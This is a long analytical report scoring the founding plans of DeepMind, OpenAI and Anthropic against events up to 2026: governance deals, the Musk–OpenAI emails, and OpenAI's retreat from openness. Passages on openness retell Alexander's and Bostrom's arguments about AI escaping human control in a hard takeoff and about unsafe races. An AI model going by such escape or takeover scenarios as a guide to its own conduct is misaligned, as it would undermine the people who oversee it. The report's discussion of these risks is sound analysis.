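# How well the founding strategies of AGI labs anticipated the following decade

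## The labs, their founding documents and how to score them

The founders of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic thought someone might well build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within their working lives, and they planned around that. AGI means AI able to do the range of cognitive work people do. The founders' plans contain guesses about when AGI would arrive, what it would cost, who ought to control it, how much of the research outsiders should see, and whether work on safety could keep pace. Some of the guesses include dates or dollar figures. DeepMind turned sixteen in November 2026 and OpenAI is almost eleven, so many of the guesses can now be checked.

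### Three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They aimed to "solve intelligence" and use the result to advance science, a phrase the Francis Crick Institute still used when it introduced a lecture by Hassabis. Google bought the company in January 2014. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (Agence France-Presse, 2014) cited reports of a price between $400 million and $500 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house deep-learning team, to form Google DeepMind.

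OpenAI was founded in response to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was coming anyway he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection of the founders' correspondence, includes the message. Musk was perhaps more worried than Altman. The following February he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

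OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December 2015 with *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), which described it as a nonprofit with no need to earn a return and with $1 billion in pledges. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, directed research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and gave any excess to the nonprofit. The business, overseen by a nonprofit, is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

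Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Their theory was that useful safety research needs access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind's owner, and Anthropic's founders had come to doubt OpenAI. This affects the scoring because a fair share of what each group wrote is a prediction about a rival.

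### Training, chips, scaling, self-play, alignment

All three labs build on deep learning, which uses neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the network's general structure, but they don't write the finished program by hand, because the parameters are learned from the data.

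The arithmetic is simple and most of it can be done in parallel, so it runs best on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games, or on newer chips designed for AI. Researchers call the available processing power "compute" and measure it in operations, chips or money. In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk why compute had suddenly become strategically important. A big cluster of machines used to let a lab run more experiments at once, but not much larger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several teams worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs on one job, and an experiment could be a hundred times bigger than a single machine allowed, in about the same time. Scaling, the approach that follows from this, means improving models mainly by adding compute, data and parameters while leaving the basic method largely unchanged.

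In self-play, an AI learns without human examples by competing against copies of itself. Because its opponent improves at the same rate, the task never gets too easy or hopelessly hard. Sutskever compared self-play to a group of children, who will always challenge each other. This method works most naturally in games with rules and a clear winner. Later versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned this way.

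Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability, since a very able system can pursue the wrong goal effectively. When OpenAI listed its worries about AGI in 2019, the first was that machines would pursue goals their operator had specified badly.

### What the record consists of

This report relies mainly on four kinds of evidence, each of which needs some care to interpret: OpenAI's December 2015 announcement, the founders' emails, OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, and interviews and essays by founders.

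OpenAI's founding announcement exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has "as possible". Because the second version lacks the safety condition, OpenAI will score worse on openness when judged against it.

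The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for abandoning the founding mission. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI replied within about a week by publishing some of Musk's emails. That post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit. In December, OpenAI published a longer selection with its own timeline and commentary, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). More came out in court filings, and much more at the trial. The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and received hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

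Nearly every document in this collection is there because one side thought it would help its case, so the quotations can be selective. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains an example. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the notes of the 2017 call, however, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also some kind of corporation. The quoted words are genuine, but in the full sentence he is asking how to move away from a non-profit. OpenAI also leaves things out. Its version of a long email from Brockman, dated 31 January 2018, omits a remark, present in the compilation, that Hassabis had created an industry body "to steal OpenAI's thunder". There are also small errors, such as in OpenAI's December post, which puts three replies from September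 2017 at the same minute, while the compilation spreads them over two days.

The two sides also disputed what the documents mean. The Next Web reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers read entries in Brockman's private journal as suggesting that he "intended to deceive" about the organisation's charitable purpose; OpenAI's lawyers called the same entries cherry-picked. The verdict did not settle this dispute because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

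A subtler problem is that OpenAI's announcement was partly a job advertisement. Brockman said in November that the messaging mostly had to appeal to researchers they wanted to hire, and three days before the launch Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The announcement is also vaguer about time than the private letters are. OpenAI publicly called the arrival of human-level AI hard to predict, while its founders mentioned years in private.

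Private letters were also written partly to persuade. Most of the surviving ones went to Musk, a major donor, and the boldest predictions often accompany a request for hardware or money. In the January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people" that AGI might come within ten years. Strictly, this is a report about fundraising, though people often read it as a forecast, and Brockman presumably believed what he was telling the donors.

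The public record is thinner for labs that were never sued. Vicarious, a Californian startup that Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded in 2010, had ambitions similar to DeepMind's, but its founders' emails never became court exhibits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, absorbed it in 2022. Founders whose expectations were badly wrong will often have run out of money and left few documents, so the surviving record probably makes AI founders as a group look more foresighted than they were. The evidence is also uneven among the surviving labs. DeepMind and Anthropic have no archive like OpenAI's, so the evidence for them is mostly interviews and essays. An interview can count as a forecast only if it was published before the event. A founder's later memory of having expected something is much weaker evidence.

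### Forecasts, assumptions and commitments

These statements include forecasts, assumptions and commitments, though people tend to call them all "predictions". OpenAI's Charter contains all three. A forecast is a stated expectation about the world that events can prove right or wrong, such as OpenAI's expectation that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future. An assumption is a belief the plan depends on, so if it is false, the plan is a bad one even when every step goes well. OpenAI assumed that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A commitment is a promise about one's own conduct. In the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

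A broken commitment may show bad faith, a change of mind for good reasons, or a founder's failure to foresee the pressure the company would be under. Only the last has much to do with foresight. Commitments can also lapse without anyone breaking them. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the stop-and-assist promise, yet the 2018 Charter was still on its website that August. Commitments are therefore best scored as kept, broken, withdrawn or never tested, and assumptions by whether the world turned out as the plan required.

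### Scoring rules

A forecast with a date is right if the event happened by that date and wrong otherwise. This rule counts near misses as wrong, so late events also get a delay ratio, which is the time the event took divided by the time forecast. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month. By OpenAI's account, its program beat the world's best players on 11 August. It took 60 days instead of the forecast 30, so the delay ratio is 2.

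But Sutskever had written again on 20 July, and he still gave it a month. Measured from that email, the same event took 22 days out of 31, a ratio of about 0.7, which is comfortably early. Forecasters who keep updating will nearly always look good on their last update, so the fair starting point is the earliest dated version, with revisions reported alongside it. If an event still hasn't happened, the ratio is a minimum, so a three-year forecast still unfulfilled after nine years has a delay ratio of at least 3.

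For quantities the measure is the size of the error, best given as a factor, since costs and compute in AI tend to grow by multiples. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted 120 staff by January 2019; in March 2019 OpenAI put the number at around 100. The figure was too high by a factor of 1.2. (It was a hiring plan, so it is weak evidence about foresight, but the arithmetic is the same for a forecast.)

Probabilities need something else, because a 70% forecast is not simply wrong when the event fails to happen. The usual tool is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For $N$ yes-or-no forecasts it is

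$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take an invented forecaster who gave 80% to a product launch that happened, 30% to a merger that did not, and 90% to a breakthrough that did not. The penalties are $0.2^2 = 0.04$, $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and their average is about 0.31. Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Two of the three forecasts leaned the right way, and the one confident miss still left this forecaster worse off than a coin.

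The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest exactly when $p = q$.

The founding record has few explicit probabilities, and most of them are hard to score. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%," provided there was no dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI went on to raise billions, so the condition failed and the forecast should not be scored. Without the condition, which OpenAI's March 2024 post drops when it paraphrases him, the forecast would get the maximum penalty. In February 2016 Musk had guessed that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would likely move past 10% in two to three years. Read as a 10% forecast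 for early 2019, this gets a Brier penalty of only 0.01, which is almost uninformative because Brier scores need dozens of forecasts to mean much.

### Hindsight and moving definitions

Readers who know how things turned out will notice the accurate predictions first. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient, which looks very good now. In the same email he argued that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the most promising way to fund it, and said he could see nothing else reaching Google's scale of capital within a decade. OpenAI took Microsoft's money the next year. Quoting only one of these predictions would make his foresight look better or worse than it was, so a fair score has to cover every checkable claim in a document, including the dull and forgotten ones.

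Hindsight also leads readers to stretch vague wording until it fits what happened. The term "AGI" is the worst case. The 2015 announcement describes AI reaching human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". The Charter draft that Altman sent to Musk on 2 April 2018 defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work, and the published text dropped "creative". An AI that could design buildings and write films but not stack shelves might meet the draft definition but not the published one, because so much paid work is physical. AGI could arrive years earlier under one of these definitions than under another, and a lab with something to gain could pick whichever suited it. A forecast therefore has to be scored against the definition its author was using at the time. If the author gave none, the score should be a range, from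 the loosest reasonable reading to the strictest.

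## DeepMind's plan for one leading lab under outside oversight

DeepMind's founders thought the safest route to AGI was for one careful group to get there well ahead of everyone else. A lab with no close competitor can stop and study a system it doesn't understand. If a rival is three months behind, every pause shrinks the lead, and the lab's leaders may decide, not unreasonably, that the rival is less careful and that pausing would make things worse. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause later addressed the same worry. DeepMind planned to gather the best researchers in one place before a race started, and to let a board that included outsiders govern what they built.

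Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, calls this a "singleton" scenario in his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, much like the Manhattan Project. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis brought up the comparison himself. Hassabis liked the fact that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside DeepMind's first office.

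These are memories from years later, so they are weak evidence of what Hassabis expected in 2010. Musk, an opponent, provided better evidence in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him stress because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*). That is a hostile paraphrase, but it shows that people outside the company already connected it with the idea.

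At first the founders expected independence to keep the project safe. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Hassabis had always told his employees DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to stop its technology becoming dangerous. The plan to stay independent lasted about two years. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students (one of them Sutskever) published a paper on image recognition that surprised the field, and then auctioned themselves to the technology companies. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out. Google won at $44 million, more than ten times what DeepMind had raised at the start. Hassabis thought an independent lab could no longer find enough money to gather the best researchers, and he decided to sell.

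### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind, more than the press first reported. The founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions.

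Mallaby gives a less high-minded account of Facebook's attempt to buy DeepMind. Over dinner, Hassabis mentioned augmented reality and 3-D printing, found Zuckerberg as excited about them as about AI, and concluded that he wasn't serious. Both accounts could be true. If the founders did turn down money to keep their conditions, that is stronger evidence that they meant them than anything they have said in interviews.

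The oversight condition was also backed by a contract. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, revealed that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. One of Hodson's sources said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous work. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement or the board.

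Even read charitably, the agreement had gaps. The companies never named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell how independent it was, and seats for three founders would have made it less independent. The timing was a bigger problem. A board with authority over AGI "whenever it may be created" has little to do until somebody declares that AGI exists, and by then the owner may have spent many years building its business around earlier technology. Hodson describes the board's powers in some detail but reports no decisions it had made.

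### The safety board meets at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk attended, along with Google co-founder Larry Page and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind and had lost his stake when it was sold. Seventeen weeks later OpenAI launched, with Musk and Hoffman among its backers. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt double-crossed because he had invited the two men in good faith and they had backed a competitor after hearing DeepMind's plans.

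The rivalry that the safety board was meant to prevent seems to have begun before the board met. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did, but Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk had no serious compute. Altman first emailed Musk about a rival to Google in May 2015, 81 days before the meeting. At Musk's birthday party that July, Musk and Page argued about whether machines might replace humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to that insult in his April 2026 testimony, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI would probably have existed without the board meeting, but the meeting showed its future backers what DeepMind was planning.

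In his May email, Altman also asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could get many of the top fifty or so researchers to join. This was DeepMind's plan under a different owner. OpenAI's founders largely agreed with Hassabis that AGI was coming and that a single project might decide how it went, which is why they were unwilling to leave that project to him. In September 2017 Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they both feared Hassabis might create one. The following February Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Musk, told Musk there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. According to AIChief, Brockman testified in 2026 that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner with him and Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

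A single leading project is stable only if everyone able to start another trusts the people running it, and the more they believe is at stake, the more trust they need. Choosing board members more carefully would not have fixed this flaw in the plan. The founders seem to have assumed that people who shared their fears would want to join them.

The board had a similar problem. Useful overseers had to take AGI seriously when few people did, understand the research, and be independent of Google. In 2015, the people who met these requirements and could also stand up to Page were mostly wealthy technologists, who were also best placed to fund a competitor. Judges or retired civil servants would have been less likely to fund one, though they might have understood much less of the research.

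DeepMind fought for its researchers. On the eve of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers", according to an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk later testified that Page, Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin did everything they could to keep Sutskever. After that, Mallaby says, DeepMind was fairly relaxed about OpenAI until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It had some reason to be. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, and AlphaGo's victory came in 2016.

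The plan made a good assumption about who would lead for the next few years, but its assumption that the leader would have no competitors was wrong within 23 months of DeepMind's sale to Google. That was never true even inside Google, which kept DeepMind and Google Brain as separate, competing labs for nine years. Sutskever, the recruit DeepMind most wanted to keep out of OpenAI, worked at Google Brain.

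### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's leaders sought a stronger form of independence in an effort code-named Project Mario, according to an excerpt from Mallaby's book in the magazine Colossus. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, neither could win a vote without the support of at least two independents. This would have transferred far more power than an ethics panel that waits for AGI. In 2016 the proposal reached the stage of a term sheet, which outlines a deal before lawyers write the binding contract.

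Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. This made business sense. If search, advertising and phones are all going to run on AI, a company can't sensibly let its main source of AI answer to a board where it can be outvoted. But the objection grows stronger as the research succeeds. DeepMind's founders had assumed that Google would give up control of the technology when it became most valuable, and Pichai was already unwilling years before then.

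The founders also planned to raise $5 billion to leave Google. Hoffman, who had sat in the SpaceX meeting and then helped fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of it. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered about fourteen years of losses at that rate. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, says that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

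Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, but Hassabis had the loyalty of his staff. Hodson thought this gave him considerable power, because Google would rather have DeepMind's researchers work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But the threat of losing them depended on the founders being ready to leave, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could do so with their full payment from the sale.

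Meanwhile, DeepMind's health work showed on a small scale how much control ownership gave Google. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build software that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and had appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent outsiders to oversee it. He also promised that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the partners' consent, so on a strict reading the promise about data still stood.

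The panel's members could criticise the reorganisation in public, but they could not stop it. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. People familiar with the episode said that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director; DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, disagreed with Bracken. He argued that members' freedom to speak in public gave "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, and he may be right, at least about openness.

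The talks about independence ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, and that Alphabet had called off the negotiations. An ethics board would still review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would fill most of the seats. Under the 2016 plan, insiders from both companies would have needed outside votes.

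The assumption that a board with outsiders could govern a leading lab therefore failed early. The owner never gave the board the power to make decisions, so nobody learned whether it would have made good ones. The 2014 agreement about AGI may in a narrow sense still be untested, since neither company has declared that AGI exists.

### DeepMind inside Google, 2023 to 2026

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The stated aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Around then, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google now had a single project, but it had combined the labs because a competitor was ahead, which DeepMind's founders had hoped to avoid.

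The merger also complicated the ban on military use. From 2023 the lab worked mainly on Gemini, the family of models behind Google's own products, and it became very hard to separate DeepMind technology from the rest of Google's AI. Google had ruled out AI for weapons in its 2018 principles, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. In February 2025 it dropped that pledge. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, signed the blog post announcing the change and argued in it that democracies should lead in AI. That December the US Defense Department launched an AI platform for its staff, with Gemini as the first model.

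The condition, as Metz and colleagues report its wording, no longer holds. It is less clear whether Google broke it, because the text of the agreement is not public and one of the founders who had demanded the ban put his name to the new policy. It is probably fairest to say that the ban was withdrawn after eleven years with a founder's consent.

The sale has become harder to defend on the grounds that having Hassabis in the room when Google made decisions mattered more than formal guarantees. That argument looked fairly strong from 2023, when he ran all of Google's frontier research, but on 5 August 2026 he gave up the post of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president and does not have the title of chief executive, according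 to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. In his farewell note, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". He may well have more influence as a chairman without daily operations to run, but when he negotiated for a separate entity in 2013, he was seeking control.

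The talent has scattered too. Before the reshuffle, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some people at the company blamed low morale. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models and is back near the front. In the spring of 2026, Mallaby thought that Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were "super close" and that a different one would be best in three months. He also named DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba in China as serious competitors. The plan had called for one leading lab, but this makes three at the front and at least six in contention. A looser definition of a frontier model would add Musk's AI company and several more.

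### Whether Google's money made up for it

The best defence of the sale is that DeepMind could not have paid for its research any other way. Hodson writes that in 2014 Hassabis had plenty of cash and an outline of a business that would fund research by making games. But Mallaby says that Peter Thiel's investment firm, the first big backer, had lost patience with a company that couldn't name its product, and that DeepMind needed far more capital than it could have raised on its own. Later costs support Mallaby's account. A games business would have struggled to cover the £200 million that DeepMind spent on staff alone in 2017, and by 2014 no investor had put a billion dollars into a lab of this kind.

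Hassabis deserves credit for judging early that AGI research would need the computers and cash flow of a very large company, and for choosing a buyer that had both. The money also gave DeepMind time to keep working on hard problems. After two years its protein-folding team had the best system in the world, and the team's leader wanted to declare victory. Hassabis replaced him and kept going, and two years later the team had solved the problem. When a reporter asked at Davos in 2026 whether he felt pressed to earn money through advertising, he could say that he felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. Mallaby cites leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI needs to raise $660 billion by 2030, and doubts that it can. The $5 billion that DeepMind hoped to leave with is less than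 1% of that sum.

Still, the independent labs found investors. Anthropic had $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google by the end of 2023, and the Associated Press reported that its stock market listing in November 2026 raised about $81 billion. The claim that only a parent company could pay for frontier research was roughly true in 2014 but no longer true within a decade. Google's cash also didn't protect DeepMind from commercial pressure for long. From 2023 Hassabis was racing to catch up with a rival chatbot, much as he might have been if DeepMind had relied on its own investors.

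DeepMind's need for Google's money also doesn't explain why Google had to own the lab, since Google can supply money and computers to labs it doesn't own, as it did for Anthropic. On the day Hassabis stepped aside, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing. Google gives up much less than it would have by releasing DeepMind, since Dean's company is new and Gemini stays at Google. But the arrangement is close to what DeepMind's founders spent years asking for, and they would have recognized Dean's reason for wanting it. He told the New York Times that outside a public company, his team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

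## Whether OpenAI would share its research

OpenAI's founders promised the public nearly the opposite of the secluded project that DeepMind's founders wanted. When the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk about the launch in December 2015, he asked whether their work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He said that anything the group developed would be available to all. Within a week, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reproduced the exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay attacking the idea.

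In its more carefully worded written announcement, OpenAI promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish, but it did not promise to release everything. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* also quoted the launch text with its original safety condition. The condition seems to have been a late addition, because it appears in neither of the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted three days before the launch.

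In private, the founders had never planned to give everything away. In a 24 June 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman proposed to Musk that they have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Another email in the archives shows that Altman suggested a stronger safeguard in November, three weeks before he told Levy that everyone would get everything. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect.

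### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's answer

Alexander imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this, so he works faster and wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to be careful, which is more or less what DeepMind's founders hoped too. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on without testing it.

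Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. There would then be many similar systems, people could adjust them over time, and the main worry would be who owned them. He doubted both conditions. Evolution, he argued, took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He thought that once researchers understood the basic principles, further progress might mostly require adding more simulated neurons. In such a "hard takeoff", a program about as clever as a cow could far surpass humans a month later. Tests on the cow-level program would reveal little about the superhuman one, and nobody would own an AI long enough for fair distribution to matter.

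On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent Musk the essay and told him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied 48 minutes later and largely accepted the argument. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". According to OpenAI, Musk replied "Yup".

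Planning to become less open later is a reasonable answer to Alexander only if a lab can tell when AI is getting close. In a hard takeoff, the lab would have very little warning, so the plan would fail in the case that worried him. Sutskever's email does not address this problem.

Two months later Brockman drafted a similar answer for a fact-checker from Wired, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". He wrote that this seemed best in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. He showed the draft to Musk, who thought it sounded good. Wired's article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, reported that OpenAI would eventually share "most---if not all---of this research". The founders were therefore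 not exactly hiding their reservations, but many people remembered Altman's launch interview, which was the exception.

### Whether many AIs would keep each other in check

The founders also replied that wide distribution would itself make AI safer. When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Gizmodo compared his argument about many AIs to the argument that a good guy with a gun would have stopped a bad guy with a gun. Brockman made the same case to Wired more modestly, adding that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers".

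The most careful criticism came from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* several of OpenAI's backers had read. He circulated a technical report in 2016 and published the journal version, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in 2017. In the acknowledgements he thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion. Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them, and the race becomes closer. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished, a team that does this work in a close race may lose the lead to a less careful one. So may a team whose safety method makes its AI run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

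Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect people. Competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. AIs copied from one template may all have the same flaw, and open development makes shared code more likely. A balance of power among AIs might not last, or it might leave humans like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, looking for a strong state to protect them.

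Bostrom wasn't against openness in general. He thought that sharing safety techniques was plainly good, and that outsiders could help because developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Openness in the early years also did little harm, since the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage. This supports Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. But Bostrom noticed that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no reason to believe that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, so they have just as much reason to race.

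People who worried about AI safety did not agree on any of this, as Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI*, and many of them feared leaving AGI in a few hands. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI might need so much computing that Dr. Amoral could download the plans but would not have the computers to run them. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* objected that publishing would create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety. Karpathy, who was in OpenAI's circle, later raised a commercial version of this worry, that richer rivals could copy whatever the lab published and run it at a larger scale.

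### What OpenAI kept back, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

For its first three years OpenAI largely did as it had advertised, publishing papers and free tools for other researchers. But its stated commitment to openness weakened before its practice changed. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission descriptions in the yearly tax returns OpenAI files as a nonprofit. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and in 2018 it deleted that sentence. Its Charter of April 2018 made Sutskever's private forecast public and gave a reason for it. OpenAI still described itself there as publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

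The first big test came ten months later, in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a small version of the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code. GPT-2 was a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The only reason OpenAI gave for withholding the rest was the risk of misuse: people might generate fake news, spam or impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and the nine-month delay certainly brought OpenAI a lot of attention.

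By then outsiders were noticing a wider change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised a report by the journalist Karen Hao. She spent three days at OpenAI's office and found a "misalignment" between what the company professed in public and how it worked in private.

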